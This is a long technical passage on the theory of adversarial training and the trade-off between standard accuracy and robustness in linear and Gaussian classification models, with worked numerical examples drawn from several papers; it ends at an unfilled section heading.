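Multiplying the first line by p/(1 − p) gives p²A/(1 − p) + pB. Because p is at least one half, the first term is at least (1 − p)A, so the accuracy under attack is at most p/(1 − p) times the standard error.

For p = 0.95 the factor is 19. The averaging classifier has δ = 0.135%, so its robust accuracy can be at most about 2.6%, and it is actually 0.13%. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy the cap is also 95%, and the classifier that uses only x₁ reaches it.

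*Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) calls the model somewhat misleading because it suggests that non-robust features alone can give the best possible accuracy. In this example they come close, but the most accurate classifier uses both kinds of feature. Its standard accuracy is 99.95%, and its robust accuracy is about 0.5%.

The proof assumes nothing about the form of the classifier or the amount of training data, so the theorem covers neural networks and the best classifier that unlimited data could produce, as well as linear classifiers. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) describe it more narrowly, as a result about linear classifiers, in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*.

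### How adversarial training removes the weak weights

Tsipras and colleagues also worked out which boundary a linear support vector machine learns when trained on the whole distribution. Its loss on an input is max(0, 1 − y(w·x)), with an added ℓ2 penalty on the weights. The weak features are interchangeable, so they all receive the same weight, and the only remaining choice is how to divide the weight between them and x₁. If η is at least 4/√d, a weight vector of length 1 spread over the weak features gives a typical score of 4 or more, while one placed entirely on x₁ gives a score of size 1 that sometimes has the wrong sign. For p up to 0.975, ordinary training therefore produces a classifier that relies mainly on the weak features and has over 99% standard accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy at ε = 2η.

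Adversarial training replaces the loss with max(0, 1 − y(w·x) + ε‖w‖₁). A weak feature with weight w_j contributes −w_j·yx_j + ε|w_j| inside the max. Its average contribution is at least (ε − η)|w_j|, which is nonnegative when ε ≥ η. The contribution also varies randomly across inputs, and because the loss is convex, this variation cannot lower the average loss. Setting a nonzero w_j to zero therefore never increases the average loss, and it strictly reduces the penalty. This holds for every weak feature, so only the weight on x₁ remains.

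The new boundary is the hyperplane x₁ = 0, which is perpendicular to the averaging classifier's boundary and about 73 degrees from the nearest-centroid boundary. The typical ℓ∞ distance from an input to the boundary rises from 0.03 for the averaging classifier to 1, while the ℓ2 distance falls from 3 to 1. Standard accuracy drops from 99.87% to 95%. If η shrinks like 1/√d, this drop in accuracy is the same in every dimension, although the attack that makes it necessary gets smaller as d grows.

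Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers that separate handwritten fives from sevens, with ε = 0.2. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label, while the adversarially trained one used only pixels above a certain correlation. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy on the test digits from 15% to 75% and lowered standard accuracy on the training digits from 98% to 94%. The paper lists standard accuracy on the test digits as 70%, which must be an error, since standard accuracy cannot be lower than robust accuracy. Ordinary training on a few strongly correlated pixels gave a classifier more robust than the adversarially trained one, so discarding the weak features by hand can be enough in a linear model.

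### When best responses go round in circles

The term ε‖w‖₁ describes an attack that adapts as soon as the weights change. Adversarial training is often described instead as alternating between finding the best attack on the current classifier and fitting a new classifier to the attacked data. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) that this alternation may never converge if each step runs to completion.

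Their features are independent given the label and have means μ_j·y, but need not be Gaussian. They call a feature non-robust if |μ_j| is at most ε. With the weak features from the example, where the mean is 0.03y and the budget 0.06, the alternation goes as follows:

1. The classifier gives the weak features positive weights. The best attack subtracts 0.06y from each, which moves their means to −0.03y.
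2. In the attacked data the weak features point to the wrong class, so the new classifier gives them negative weights.
3. The best attack on negative weights adds 0.06y to the original features, which moves their means to 0.09y.
4. The weak features now point to the right class more strongly than they did originally. The next classifier gives them positive weights again, and the cycle returns to step 1.

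Each classifier fits its training data, but those data were perturbed to attack the previous classifier. Balcan and colleagues proved that the weight on a non-robust feature never keeps the same sign for two rounds in a row. The weights could still converge by shrinking to zero, but the proof rules this out when there are enough weak features, the weight penalty is strong enough and the attack budget is more than twice each weak feature's mean.

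Yet the game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices (here an attack and a classifier) in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. Balcan and colleagues constructed one in which the attacker uses the full budget on the robust features but shifts each non-robust feature only until its mean is zero, which takes 0.03 of the available 0.06 in the example. A feature with mean zero in both classes doesn't help the classifier, so the classifier gives it no weight and the attacker gains nothing by shifting it further. They also proved that every equilibrium has the same classifier, with zero weight on all non-robust features. Minimising the loss that contains ε‖w‖₁ also gives those features zero weight.

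Alternation does not stay at this equilibrium even if it starts there. Once the weak weights are zero, shifting the weak features does not affect the loss, and the standard formula for the best attack, −yε sign(w), leaves them unchanged. The 10,000 weak features are still useful when the next classifier is trained, so it gives them positive weights.

In a simulation with 2,000 features, p = 0.7, weak means of 0.01 and a budget of 0.02, alternation produced a classifier with 100% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Training on the exact adversarial loss gave 70% standard and robust accuracy, as the theory predicts. On handwritten zeros and ones, with a budget of 64/255 and five gradient steps between attacks, robust accuracy after ten rounds was about 20% for alternation and 80% for the exact loss.

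The results depend heavily on the number of gradient steps between attacks. With one step, the two methods reached similar robust accuracy on the digits. A second step lowered alternation's accuracy by about 10 points, and with three steps the drop was almost 20. Adversarial training usually computes a new attack before every step, so it follows the slope of the adversarial loss, which is convex for a linear model. The non-convergence theorem is therefore a reason not to reuse old attacks for too long, but it doesn't show that ordinary adversarial training of linear models fails. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023), a study of adversarial training in neural networks, also notes that game-theoretic results of this kind cover only toy models.

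### Which assumptions force the trade-off

The theorem requires a budget ε of at least 2η, and the results change considerably for smaller budgets. The table gives the accuracy of three linear classifiers in the running example. The third has the score 1.5x₁ + S/100, where S is the sum of the weak features.

| Classifier | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 97.7% | 50% | 0.13% |
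| Reliable feature alone | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Both | 99.7% | 98.4% | 88% | 5% |

At ε = 0.01 the weak features are more accurate than the reliable one even under attack, so there is no reason to drop them. At ε = 0.03 the attacker can cancel their means, and no classifier can exceed 95% robust accuracy. But the third classifier loses only 7 points of robust accuracy and gains almost 5 points of standard accuracy. Adversarial training would not find this compromise, because it minimizes only the loss under attack and drops the weak features as soon as ε reaches η. The severe trade-off appears when ε is between η and 2η.

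If p were 1, x₁ alone would classify every example correctly, and accuracy and robustness would not conflict. The cap on robust accuracy stops mattering even before p reaches 1. For a classifier as accurate as the averaging one, the cap rises from 2.6% at p = 0.95 to 13% at p = 0.99, and it exceeds 100% at p = 0.999. Ordinary training could still choose a fragile boundary, because a weight vector of a given length typically produces three times as large a score when its weight is on the weak features as when it is on x₁.

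The model has only one reliable feature, and a few more would remove most of the conflict between accuracy and robustness. A majority vote of five independent features, each right 95% of the time, is right 99.88% of the time. This matches the accuracy of the 10,000 weak features, and an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.06 cannot change the vote.

Inputs may also contain robust information that a linear classifier cannot use. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, considered inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1 and each match the label with probability 51%. With 22,500 coordinates, the sign of their sum is right about 99.9% of the time. The sum is typically 450 in the direction of the label, but an ℓ∞ attack of ½ can shift it by 11,250. A linear classifier that uses one coordinate withstands the attack but is right only 51% of the time. Rounding every coordinate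 to the nearer of +1 and −1 before adding them up undoes the attack, but makes the classifier nonlinear. The trade-off here comes from the restriction to linear classifiers. Rounding does not help in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, because a shifted Gaussian value looks like any other.

Nakkiran also constructed a task in which a robust classifier must do far more than round. The label is a function of n bits that takes exponential time to compute. The input contains the bits and the label, but the label is encoded in a signal small enough for an attacker to erase. A simple classifier reads the label from this signal and makes no mistakes when it isn't attacked, but a robust classifier has to compute the label from the bits.

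The Gaussian features of the two classes overlap, so inputs with opposite labels can be arbitrarily close. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, proved that if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust to every attack of size r. They then measured the ℓ∞ distance between differently labelled training images. The smallest was 0.737 for MNIST digits, where the usual attack budget in their experiments is 0.1, and 0.212 for CIFAR-10 photographs, where it is 0.031. They concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness in image classification is not intrinsic.

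The theorem is sound, but the measurements are weaker evidence than they seem. In a sample of 10,000 inputs from the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the closest pair with opposite labels would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, because two random inputs nearly always differ a lot in at least one of their 10,000 coordinates. That sample would pass the test, even though no accurate classifier for the distribution is robust to an attack of size 0.06. Large gaps between sampled images therefore do not show that the underlying classes are separated. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution.

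For overlapping classes, Morris and colleagues bounded the distance between the boundaries of the most accurate classifier and the most robust one, allowing boundaries of any shape. If the class densities are continuous and cross cleanly at the boundary, then within any bounded region the two boundaries are at most a constant times ε apart where the most accurate classifier's boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε apart where it has corners. The constants typically grow with the dimension. The model of Tsipras and colleagues does not meet these conditions, because x₁ takes only two values. In that model, a short distance between boundaries also does not guarantee a small loss of accuracy, because a shift of 0.06 per coordinate moves almost every input across the averaging classifier's boundary.

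Robust error counts the original label as correct however the attacker changes the input. In the running example, however, a typical attacked input with a correct x₁ is over three million times more likely to come from the other class, judging by the distribution of unmodified data. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that inputs whose most probable label has changed are not proper adversarial examples, though it notes that other definitions may lead to other conclusions. In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018), Suggala, Prasad and colleagues proved that if an attack counts only when it leaves the most probable label unchanged, the most accurate classifier is also the most robust, so the trade-off disappears. They proved the same under the usual definition if the most probable label is constant within distance ε of almost every input, but the running example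 does not meet this condition.

Their definition suits the question of whether a classifier uses the evidence in an input correctly, but it suits security less well. A forged cheque is still forged after someone alters its scan to look genuine, and a bank needs the classifier to label it as forged.

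## Two Gaussian classes with unequal variances: how far the boundary turns

In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, ℓ∞ adversarial training drops a weak feature completely once the budget reaches the feature's mean. With an ℓ2 attack on two Gaussian classes, the best boundary turns gradually as the budget grows, and its direction has an exact formula.

Suppose the two classes are equally common and their inputs are Gaussian with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The eigenvectors of Σ are perpendicular directions along which the inputs vary independently, and each eigenvalue is the variance in its direction. When Σ is diagonal, these directions are the coordinate axes.

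### The best boundary without an attack

The most accurate classifier assigns each input to the class with the higher density there. For these classes, the logarithm of the ratio of the densities is 2μᵀΣ⁻¹x, so the best weight vector is

w = Σ⁻¹μ,

and the constant b is zero. If Σ is diagonal, each weight is the coordinate's mean divided by its variance. A coordinate with a small mean can therefore get a large weight if it hardly varies.

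For any linear classifier with b = 0, the number y(w·x) is Gaussian with mean w·μ and variance wᵀΣw. An ℓ2 attack with budget ε subtracts ε‖w‖₂ from it, so the robust error is

Φ( −(w·μ − ε‖w‖₂) / √(wᵀΣw) ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. Setting ε = 0 gives the standard error.

In one example, the first coordinate has mean 1 and variance 1, and the second has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01, so Σ = diag(1, 0.01) and μ = (1, 0.2). The second coordinate is the better predictor because its mean is two standard deviations from zero, while the first's is only one. The best standard weight vector is w = (1, 20), which points 87 degrees away from the axis of the first coordinate. The average score in the direction of the label is 5, and the standard error is 1.3%. But w has length 20.02, so an attack with ε = 0.3 subtracts 6.0 from every score, and the robust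 error is 67%.

### The best boundary under attack

As long as ε is smaller than the length of μ, the weight vector with the lowest robust error is

w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ,

where I is the identity matrix and the number τ solves

τ‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖₂ = ε.

The left side rises steadily from 0 towards ‖μ‖₂ as τ grows, so there is exactly one solution. Kumano proves that no classifier, linear or nonlinear, has a lower robust error.

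The proof uses a single attack that shifts every input by −yτw, a distance of τ‖w‖₂ = ε, which is the full budget. The attack moves the class means from ±μ to ±(μ − τw), which equals ±Σw by the definition of w. The attacked data form two Gaussian classes with the old covariance and new means, so the best classifier for them has the weight vector Σ⁻¹(Σw) = w. Its error is Φ(−√(wᵀΣw)). No classifier has a lower error against this attack, so none can have a robust error below this value. The linear classifier w reaches this limit because the worst attack on it moves each input a distance ε directly towards the boundary, which is the shift −yτw. The attack and the classifier are therefore best responses to each other, as in the equilibrium that Balcan and colleagues constructed for ℓ∞ attacks.

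Kumano credits closely related results from 2019 and 2020 and does not claim the formula as new. In *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) measured the difficulty of such problems by an adversarial signal-to-noise ratio, which extends the usual signal-to-noise ratio to data under attack.

With unlimited data, adversarial training finds the weight direction that minimises the robust error, even though it minimises an average loss rather than the error rate itself. For a fixed score variance, this loss falls as the mean score after the attack rises. The best weight vector therefore has the highest possible ratio of mean attacked score to standard deviation, and that ratio also determines the robust error.

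In the example with ε = 0.3, τ is about 0.297 and w is about (0.77, 0.65), which points 40 degrees from the axis of the high-variance coordinate. The worst attack cuts the mean of the low-variance coordinate from 0.2 to 0.007 and the mean of the other from 1 to 0.77, so nearly all the remaining information is in the high-variance coordinate. The table compares the best robust boundary with the standard one as the budget grows.

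| ε | τ | Angle of w | Standard error | Robust error | Robust error of the standard rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 87° | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.003 | 86° | 1.3% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 84° | 1.7% | 7.9% | 9.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.094 | 65° | 8.2% | 17.5% | 32.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.297 | 40° | 12.2% | 22.0% | 67.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.849 | 23° | 13.9% | 29.4% | 98.8% |

### Why the normal turns towards the class mean

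Along an eigenvector with variance λ, the weight is the component of μ divided by λ + τ. When τ is small, the weights strongly favour directions in which the data hardly vary. When τ is much larger than every variance, all components have nearly the same divisor and w points almost along μ, as in the nearest-centroid classifier. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the angle between w and μ never increases as τ grows. In the example μ lies at 11 degrees, so the deviation angle falls from 76 degrees without an attack to 29 degrees at ε = 0.3.

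Most of the turn happens at budgets between 0.1 and 0.3. At smaller budgets the attacker cannot cancel the low-variance coordinate's mean of 0.2, so that coordinate is still the best predictor, but at larger budgets it is nearly useless. At ε = 0.3, turning all the way to μ would go too far, because the resulting nearest-centroid classifier has a standard error of 15% and a robust error of 23%, both higher than those of the best robust rule.

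The number τ also has a meaning in ordinary training. Kumano points out that the robust weight vector minimises

½ Var(y(w·x)) − E(y(w·x)) + (τ/2)‖w‖₂²,

where E is the average and Var the variance over the data. This is a penalty on squared weights, like the ℓ2 weight decay that Galloway and colleagues applied to the handwritten digits. In this Gaussian model the right amount of weight decay gives the most robust boundary, but the amount is not proportional to the budget. Doubling ε from 0.1 to 0.2 requires a penalty more than nine times as strong.

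Adding independent Gaussian noise of variance τ to every coordinate would also change the covariance from Σ to Σ + τI. The best standard boundary for the noisy data is therefore the best robust boundary for the original data. At ε = 0.3 the noise must have a standard deviation of about 0.55 in each coordinate, so a typical noise vector is more than twice as long as the attack, and it would be longer in more dimensions. This is consistent with the poor results Goodfellow and colleagues got from random shifts only as large as the attack.

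### When robustness costs no accuracy

The robust rule multiplies the standard rule's weight along each eigenvector by λ/(λ + τ). The direction of w stays the same only if this factor is equal for every eigenvector on which μ has a component. The standard boundary is therefore also the most robust one under an ℓ2 attack only if μ lies in a single eigenspace of Σ, meaning that all the directions that separate the classes have the same variance. Directions in which the class means coincide may have any variance, because both rules give them zero weight.

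If every coordinate has variance σ², for instance, the standard and robust rules are both the nearest-centroid classifier at any budget ε below ‖μ‖₂. No other boundary has lower error under attack, but this classifier's robust error, Φ(−(‖μ‖₂ − ε)/σ), still rises with ε.

The condition is different for ℓ∞ attacks. Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, start from the same principle, that the attacker looks for the allowed shift of the means that leaves the least signal. For a diagonal Σ, the best robust weight on coordinate i is then

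sign(μ_i) · max(|μ_i| − ε, 0) / σ_i²,

where σ_i² is the coordinate's variance. This direction matches the standard one only if all the nonzero means have the same absolute size, and that size must exceed ε if the classifier is to do better than chance. The variances may differ. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues consider this much symmetry implausible in practice, so some trade-off should be normal.

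They also proved that the trade-off is small for small budgets. The standard error is at its minimum at the standard boundary, so it is flat there, and a rotation proportional to ε costs only about ε² in accuracy. More precisely, if s = √(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ), the increase in standard error is at most

Φ(−s + 2Cε²/s) − Φ(−s).

When Σ is diagonal and no mean is zero, the constant C is Σ 1/σ_i² − (Σ |μ_i|/σ_i²)²/s², where both sums run over the coordinates. C is zero when all the |μ_i| are equal. In the running example, C is 12.8. Under an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.1, the bound limits the rise in standard error to 0.43 percentage points, and the actual rise is 0.29 points.

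Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues conclude that robust classifiers with nearly perfect accuracy are possible in theory when ε is small enough. The limit on ε depends on the weak features. The bound holds only if ε is at most half of a weighted average of the |μ_i|, so ε can be at most 0.119 in the example. At ε = 0.3, the formula removes the low-variance coordinate and the standard error rises to 15.9%. The severe trade-off of Tsipras and colleagues also arises at budgets that exceed the means of the weak features, so the two results don't conflict.

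### Many weak coordinates act as one

The two-coordinate example also describes problems with thousands of coordinates. If k independent Gaussian coordinates all have mean m and variance v, we can rotate their axes so that one points along (1, 1, …, 1). Rotation preserves ℓ2 lengths, and the new coordinates are still independent with variance v. The coordinate along that direction has mean m√k, and the other k − 1 have mean zero and get no weight. The k coordinates therefore behave exactly like one coordinate with mean m√k and variance v.

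The low-variance coordinate of the example could thus stand for 100 coordinates with mean 0.02 and variance 0.01. What happens when their number rises from 100 to 2,000 depends on what else changes:

- If each mean shrinks in proportion to 1/√k and the ℓ2 budget stays at 0.3, the combined mean is still 0.2 and every number in the example stays the same.
- If each mean stays at 0.02 and the budget stays at 0.3, the combined mean grows to 0.89. Even the standard classifier then makes practically no mistakes under attack.
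- If each mean stays at 0.02 and the budget grows as 0.03√k, it reaches 1.34. This is the full length of μ, so the attacker can make the two classes identical and no classifier does better than chance.

In the last case, the attacker can change each coordinate by a fixed amount, 0.03, which exceeds the mean of each weak coordinate. With a smaller amount, such as 0.01, adding coordinates would help the classifier.

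### The data's metric and the attacker's

Ilyas and colleagues used these Gaussian classes to make their idea of non-robust features precise. Their learner fits a mean and a covariance matrix to the data by maximum likelihood and uses the resulting Σ⁻¹μ as the weight vector of a linear classifier. In the robust version, an attacker moves each training input by up to ε to make it as unlikely as possible under the fitted distribution of its class. They proved three theorems about this setting.

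According to one theorem, vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the ℓ2 distance that limits the attacker and the Mahalanobis distance defined by the fitted distribution. The Mahalanobis length of a step δ is √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), which measures the step in standard deviations. In the running example, a step of 0.1 is one standard deviation along the low-variance axis and a tenth of one along the other, though its ℓ2 length is the same in both cases. A non-robust feature is a direction in which a step is short in ℓ2 distance but long in Mahalanobis distance.

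To quantify the mismatch, Ilyas and colleagues replaced the fixed budget with a penalty on the length of the perturbation, with strength C. The attack then raises the loss of the standard model in proportion to

tr[(I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)²] − d,

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. (They print the penalty with an unsquared length, but the formula requires a squared one, since otherwise the attacker's gain would have no limit.) If the total variance is fixed, the expression is smallest when all directions have equal variance. With C = 200, it equals 3.01 for the running example and 0.04 for two coordinates that share the same total variance equally.

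This theorem concerns how well the model fits the attacked inputs, and its formula does not include μ, although misclassification does depend on μ. If the class means were (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the mismatch would still be 3.01, but the standard classifier would give the low-variance coordinate zero weight and would already be the most robust classifier. A mismatch between the metrics makes a classifier needlessly fragile only if the class means differ along directions of unequal variance, as in the condition for free robustness above.

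A further theorem describes what the robust learner fits. It recovers the true mean, but for small enough budgets its covariance matrix is

½Σ + (1/λ)I + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²),

where λ falls as ε grows. The fitted covariance blends with the identity matrix, and the increase is proportionally largest for directions of low variance. The reason is that the attacker pushes inputs away from their own class mean on all sides, so each class looks wider but stays centred in the same place. The derivation uses a simplified attack, whose squared length equals ε² only on average, and this becomes equivalent to a fixed length as the dimension grows.

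In the running example with ε = 0.3, the formula changes the variances from 1 and 0.01 to about 1.21 and 0.15. Two dimensions are too few for the simplified attack to be exact, so these numbers are only an illustration. The resulting weight vector points at 59 degrees, compared with 40 for the rule with the lowest robust error. The classifier with the 59-degree vector has a standard error of 9.5% and a robust error of about 23%. Fitting the attacked distribution therefore differs from minimising robust error, although both methods inflate the low variances. Here, the likelihood method's robust accuracy is one percentage point lower than that of the 40-degree rule, and its standard accuracy is almost three points higher.

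The remaining theorem concerns the gradient of a linear score with respect to the input, which is w. Tsipras and colleagues had observed that the input gradients of adversarially trained networks look more meaningful to people. Ilyas and colleagues proved that the largest angle the weight vector can make with μ, over all choices of μ, is smaller for the robust classifier than for the standard one. The cosine of this angle is 2√κ/(1 + κ), where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest fitted variance. In the example, the robust covariance lowers κ from 100 to about 8 and the largest angle from 79 to 52 degrees. For the rule (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, the angle shrinks or stays the same for every μ. A gradient aligned with μ looks like the difference between the average members of the two classes, which may explain why people find it easier to interpret, but neither result shows this for networks.

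### Unequal class sizes shift the boundary

If one class is more common than the other, adversarial training also moves the boundary sideways. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, analysed classes with variance 1 in every direction, so that the boundary has no reason to turn. If the positive class makes up a share π of the data, the most robust classifier under an ℓ2 attack predicts +1 when

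x·μ (1 − ε/‖μ‖₂) > ½ ln((1 − π)/π).

The attack has the same effect as moving each class mean ε closer to the midpoint. Inputs then provide weaker evidence about the class, so the optimal classifier relies more on which class is more common, and the boundary moves further towards the rarer one. When the classes are balanced, the logarithm is zero and the boundary does not move.

Dobriban and colleagues illustrated this with ‖μ‖₂ = 1, π = 0.2 and ε = 0.5. On the line through the class means, the rare class has its mean at 1 and the common class at −1. The best standard boundary crosses this line at 0.69, and the best robust boundary crosses it at 1.39, beyond the mean of the rare class. By the Gaussian error formula, moving from the standard to the robust boundary raises standard error from 11.2% to 13.7% and lowers robust error from 20.8% to 18.6%. The rise in standard error comes entirely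 from the rare class, where the standard rule misclassifies 38% of unattacked members and the robust rule 65%. A classifier that always predicts the common class would have an error of 20% with or without an attack, so the robust rule is only slightly better under attack.

No other type of classifier avoids this trade-off, not even a neural network with unlimited data. Dobriban and colleagues used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to show that for any classifier there is a linear one, with weight vector μ, whose standard and robust errors are both no higher. Moving the threshold of this linear classifier therefore gives all the best combinations of the two errors.

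Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues proved that a slight class imbalance can even increase the standard error of the most robust classifier. Without attacks, imbalance always makes Gaussian classification easier, because guessing the common class is right more often. If Σ is diagonal and all the means have the same size, a slight imbalance increases this standard error whenever ε exceeds half that size. With one coordinate of mean 1 and variance 1 and ε = 0.7, changing the class shares from 50:50 to 60:40 lowers the smallest possible standard error from 15.9% to 15.4%. The most robust classifier's standard error rises from 15.9% to 17.7%, because its boundary moves too far towards the rarer class.

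With three classes, the best robust boundaries can change discontinuously. Dobriban and colleagues placed three Gaussian classes along a line, so that the middle class occupies a slab between two parallel boundaries. If the slab is no wider than 2ε, the attacker can push every input out of it, and the slab only shrinks the regions of the outer classes. The best slab is therefore either wider than 2ε or absent.

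Suppose the means are −1, 0 and 1, the variance is 1, the two outer classes are equally common and ε = 0.4. The formulas imply that the most robust rule of this form does not predict the middle class until that class makes up about 42% of the data. The two boundaries then jump from 0 to about −2.3 and 2.3. Without an attack, a slab assigned to the middle class appears once that class exceeds 23% of the data, and it widens gradually from zero.

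### How far a boundary of any shape can move

Outside the Gaussian model, the best boundaries are usually curved and rarely have an exact formula. Morris and colleagues give bounds that still apply in this case. The distance between the most accurate boundary and the most robust one is of order ε where the most accurate boundary is smooth, and √ε at its corners. These bounds hold only within a bounded region because the distance can grow without limit, as it does in the running example, where the two boundaries are lines that cross at the origin at different angles. At distance 1 from the origin, the gap between them is 0.016 for ε = 0.05 and 0.73 for ε = 0.3. The second gap is 2.4 times ε, so the constant in the bound matters as much as the rate.

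The rates follow from how an attack changes the balance between the classes. On the most accurate boundary, the two classes have equal density. On a flat robust boundary, the density of one class at a distance ε into its own side equals the density of the other class at a distance ε into the opposite side. This condition reproduces the shifted threshold of Dobriban and colleagues. If the boundary is curved, the strip of vulnerable inputs on its outer side has a larger area than the strip on its inner side, and the robust boundary moves to compensate. For a smooth boundary, these effects are all proportional to ε.

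The robust boundary can reduce robust error more at a corner, by cutting across it. Morris and colleagues consider a wedge-shaped region in the plane and a classifier that rounds off its tip at a scale r. Rounding shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to r, and each unit of boundary exposes a strip of inputs about ε wide, so the shorter boundary reduces the error by an amount of order εr. But the classifier also mislabels an area of order r², where the densities differ by about r, which increases the error by an amount of order r³. The two effects balance when r is of order √ε. Because this calculation uses a simplified version of the robust error and considers only rounded wedges, Morris and colleagues present it as a sign, not a proof, that the √ε rate is probably the best possible.

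An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was of order ε^(1/(d+2)), which is nearly uninformative in high dimensions. With ε = 0.01 and d = 100, it equals 0.96, while √ε is 0.1. The new bound for smooth boundaries typically depends on the dimension through a constant proportional to d. Morris and colleagues also extend both bounds to classifiers fitted to a finite sample, but the number of examples they need grows exponentially with the dimension. For a smooth boundary it is roughly ε^(−2d), or 10²⁰ examples for ε = 0.1 in ten dimensions. They attribute part of this to their method of proof and hope to bring the requirement closer to ε^(−d), which is ten billion examples in the same case.

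## Separable data: which hyperplane gradient descent settles on

Two Gaussian classes overlap, so with unlimited data one weight vector minimises the logistic loss. But a finite training set is often separable, and then many hyperplanes classify every training input correctly. Doubling the weight vector of any of them doubles every score and lowers the loss, so the loss approaches zero as the weights grow but never reaches a minimum. The training algorithm therefore determines which of these hyperplanes becomes the boundary, and researchers call its preference for some solutions over others its implicit bias.

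Gradient descent, the standard algorithm, starts from some weight vector, often zero. Each step subtracts the gradient of the loss times a step size η, which moves the vector in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Most of the theory leaves out the constant b, so every boundary in this section passes through the origin.

### Why the largest margin wins

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the ℓ2 max-margin solution. This holds for every separable dataset and starting point, as long as the step size is small enough.

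Each step adds a weighted sum of the training vectors yx to w. The weight on an input with score s = y(w·x) is 1/(1 + e^s), which is close to e^(−s) once s is large. As w gets longer, the scores grow and so do the gaps between them. If the nearest input has a score of 10 and another has a score of 20, the nearest one gets about 22,000 times the weight. Eventually only the inputs closest to the boundary, the support vectors, still move w. The weight vector is then almost a positive combination of support vectors that all lie at the same distance from the boundary, and these conditions define the max-margin hyperplane.

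The argument needs a loss with an exponential tail. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that the result fails for losses with heavier tails. The result also depends on the algorithm. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, separated the data but did not approach the max-margin direction. They also point out that coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, leads to the largest margin relative to ‖w‖₁ if its steps are small enough. It therefore finds the hyperplane with the largest ℓ∞ margin without adversarial training.

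### What the attack changes

Adversarial training subtracts ε‖w‖∗ from every score. For a weight vector u of length 1, an ℓ2 attack always subtracts exactly ε, so

min y(u·x) − ε‖u‖₂ = min y(u·x) − ε,

where the minimum runs over the training set. The same u maximises this with or without the attack, and ℓ2 adversarial training keeps the max-margin limit as long as ε is smaller than the largest ℓ2 margin.

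An ℓ∞ attack subtracts ε‖u‖₁, which ranges from ε for a vector along one axis to ε√d for a vector with equal weights. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, proved that training then tends to the robust max-margin direction, the unit vector u that maximises

min y(u·x) − ε‖u‖₁.

Geometrically, we draw a cube of half-width ε around each input and separate the cubes, instead of the inputs, with the hyperplane that has the largest ℓ2 margin. As ε approaches the largest ℓ∞ margin, the normal to this hyperplane approaches the ℓ∞ max-margin direction. If ε exceeds that margin, every hyperplane misclassifies at least one input under attack. The adversarial loss then has a minimum at a finite w, and Li and colleagues showed that this w also solves ordinary training with some penalty on ‖w‖₁.

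For a training set with a single input x labelled +1, Feng and Paudice give a formula for the limit. The weight on coordinate j is proportional to sign(x_j) · max(|x_j| − ε, 0), so coordinates of magnitude at most ε get no weight and the rest shrink by ε. The best ℓ∞ rule for Gaussian classes with equal variances has the same form, with the class mean in place of x.

### Two inputs, two answers

Feng and Paudice also study a training set of two inputs, A = (1/2, 1/4) and B = (1/2, 1/2), both labelled +1, with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/4.

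Ordinary training tends to the direction (2, 1)/√5, which points at A. The distance from A to the boundary is 0.559, and B is farther away. The attack subtracts ¼ × 3/√5 ≈ 0.335, which leaves a worst-case margin of about 0.224. The direction (1, 0) has a margin of 0.5 before the attack, but the attack subtracts only 0.25, which leaves 0.25. Adversarial training therefore tends to (1, 0), which lowers the unattacked margin by 0.059 and raises the worst-case margin by 0.026. The gain is larger in the attacker's norm, where the margin rises from 0.417 to 0.5.

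The boundary turns gradually as the budget ε grows. A determines the limiting direction at every budget up to 1/4, with weights proportional to (1/2 − ε, 1/4 − ε). This direction lies 27 degrees from the first axis without an attack, 21 degrees at ε = 0.1 and 9 degrees at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.25 the attacker can cancel A's second coordinate, so the second weight is zero.

### ℓ2 attacks: the same limit, sooner

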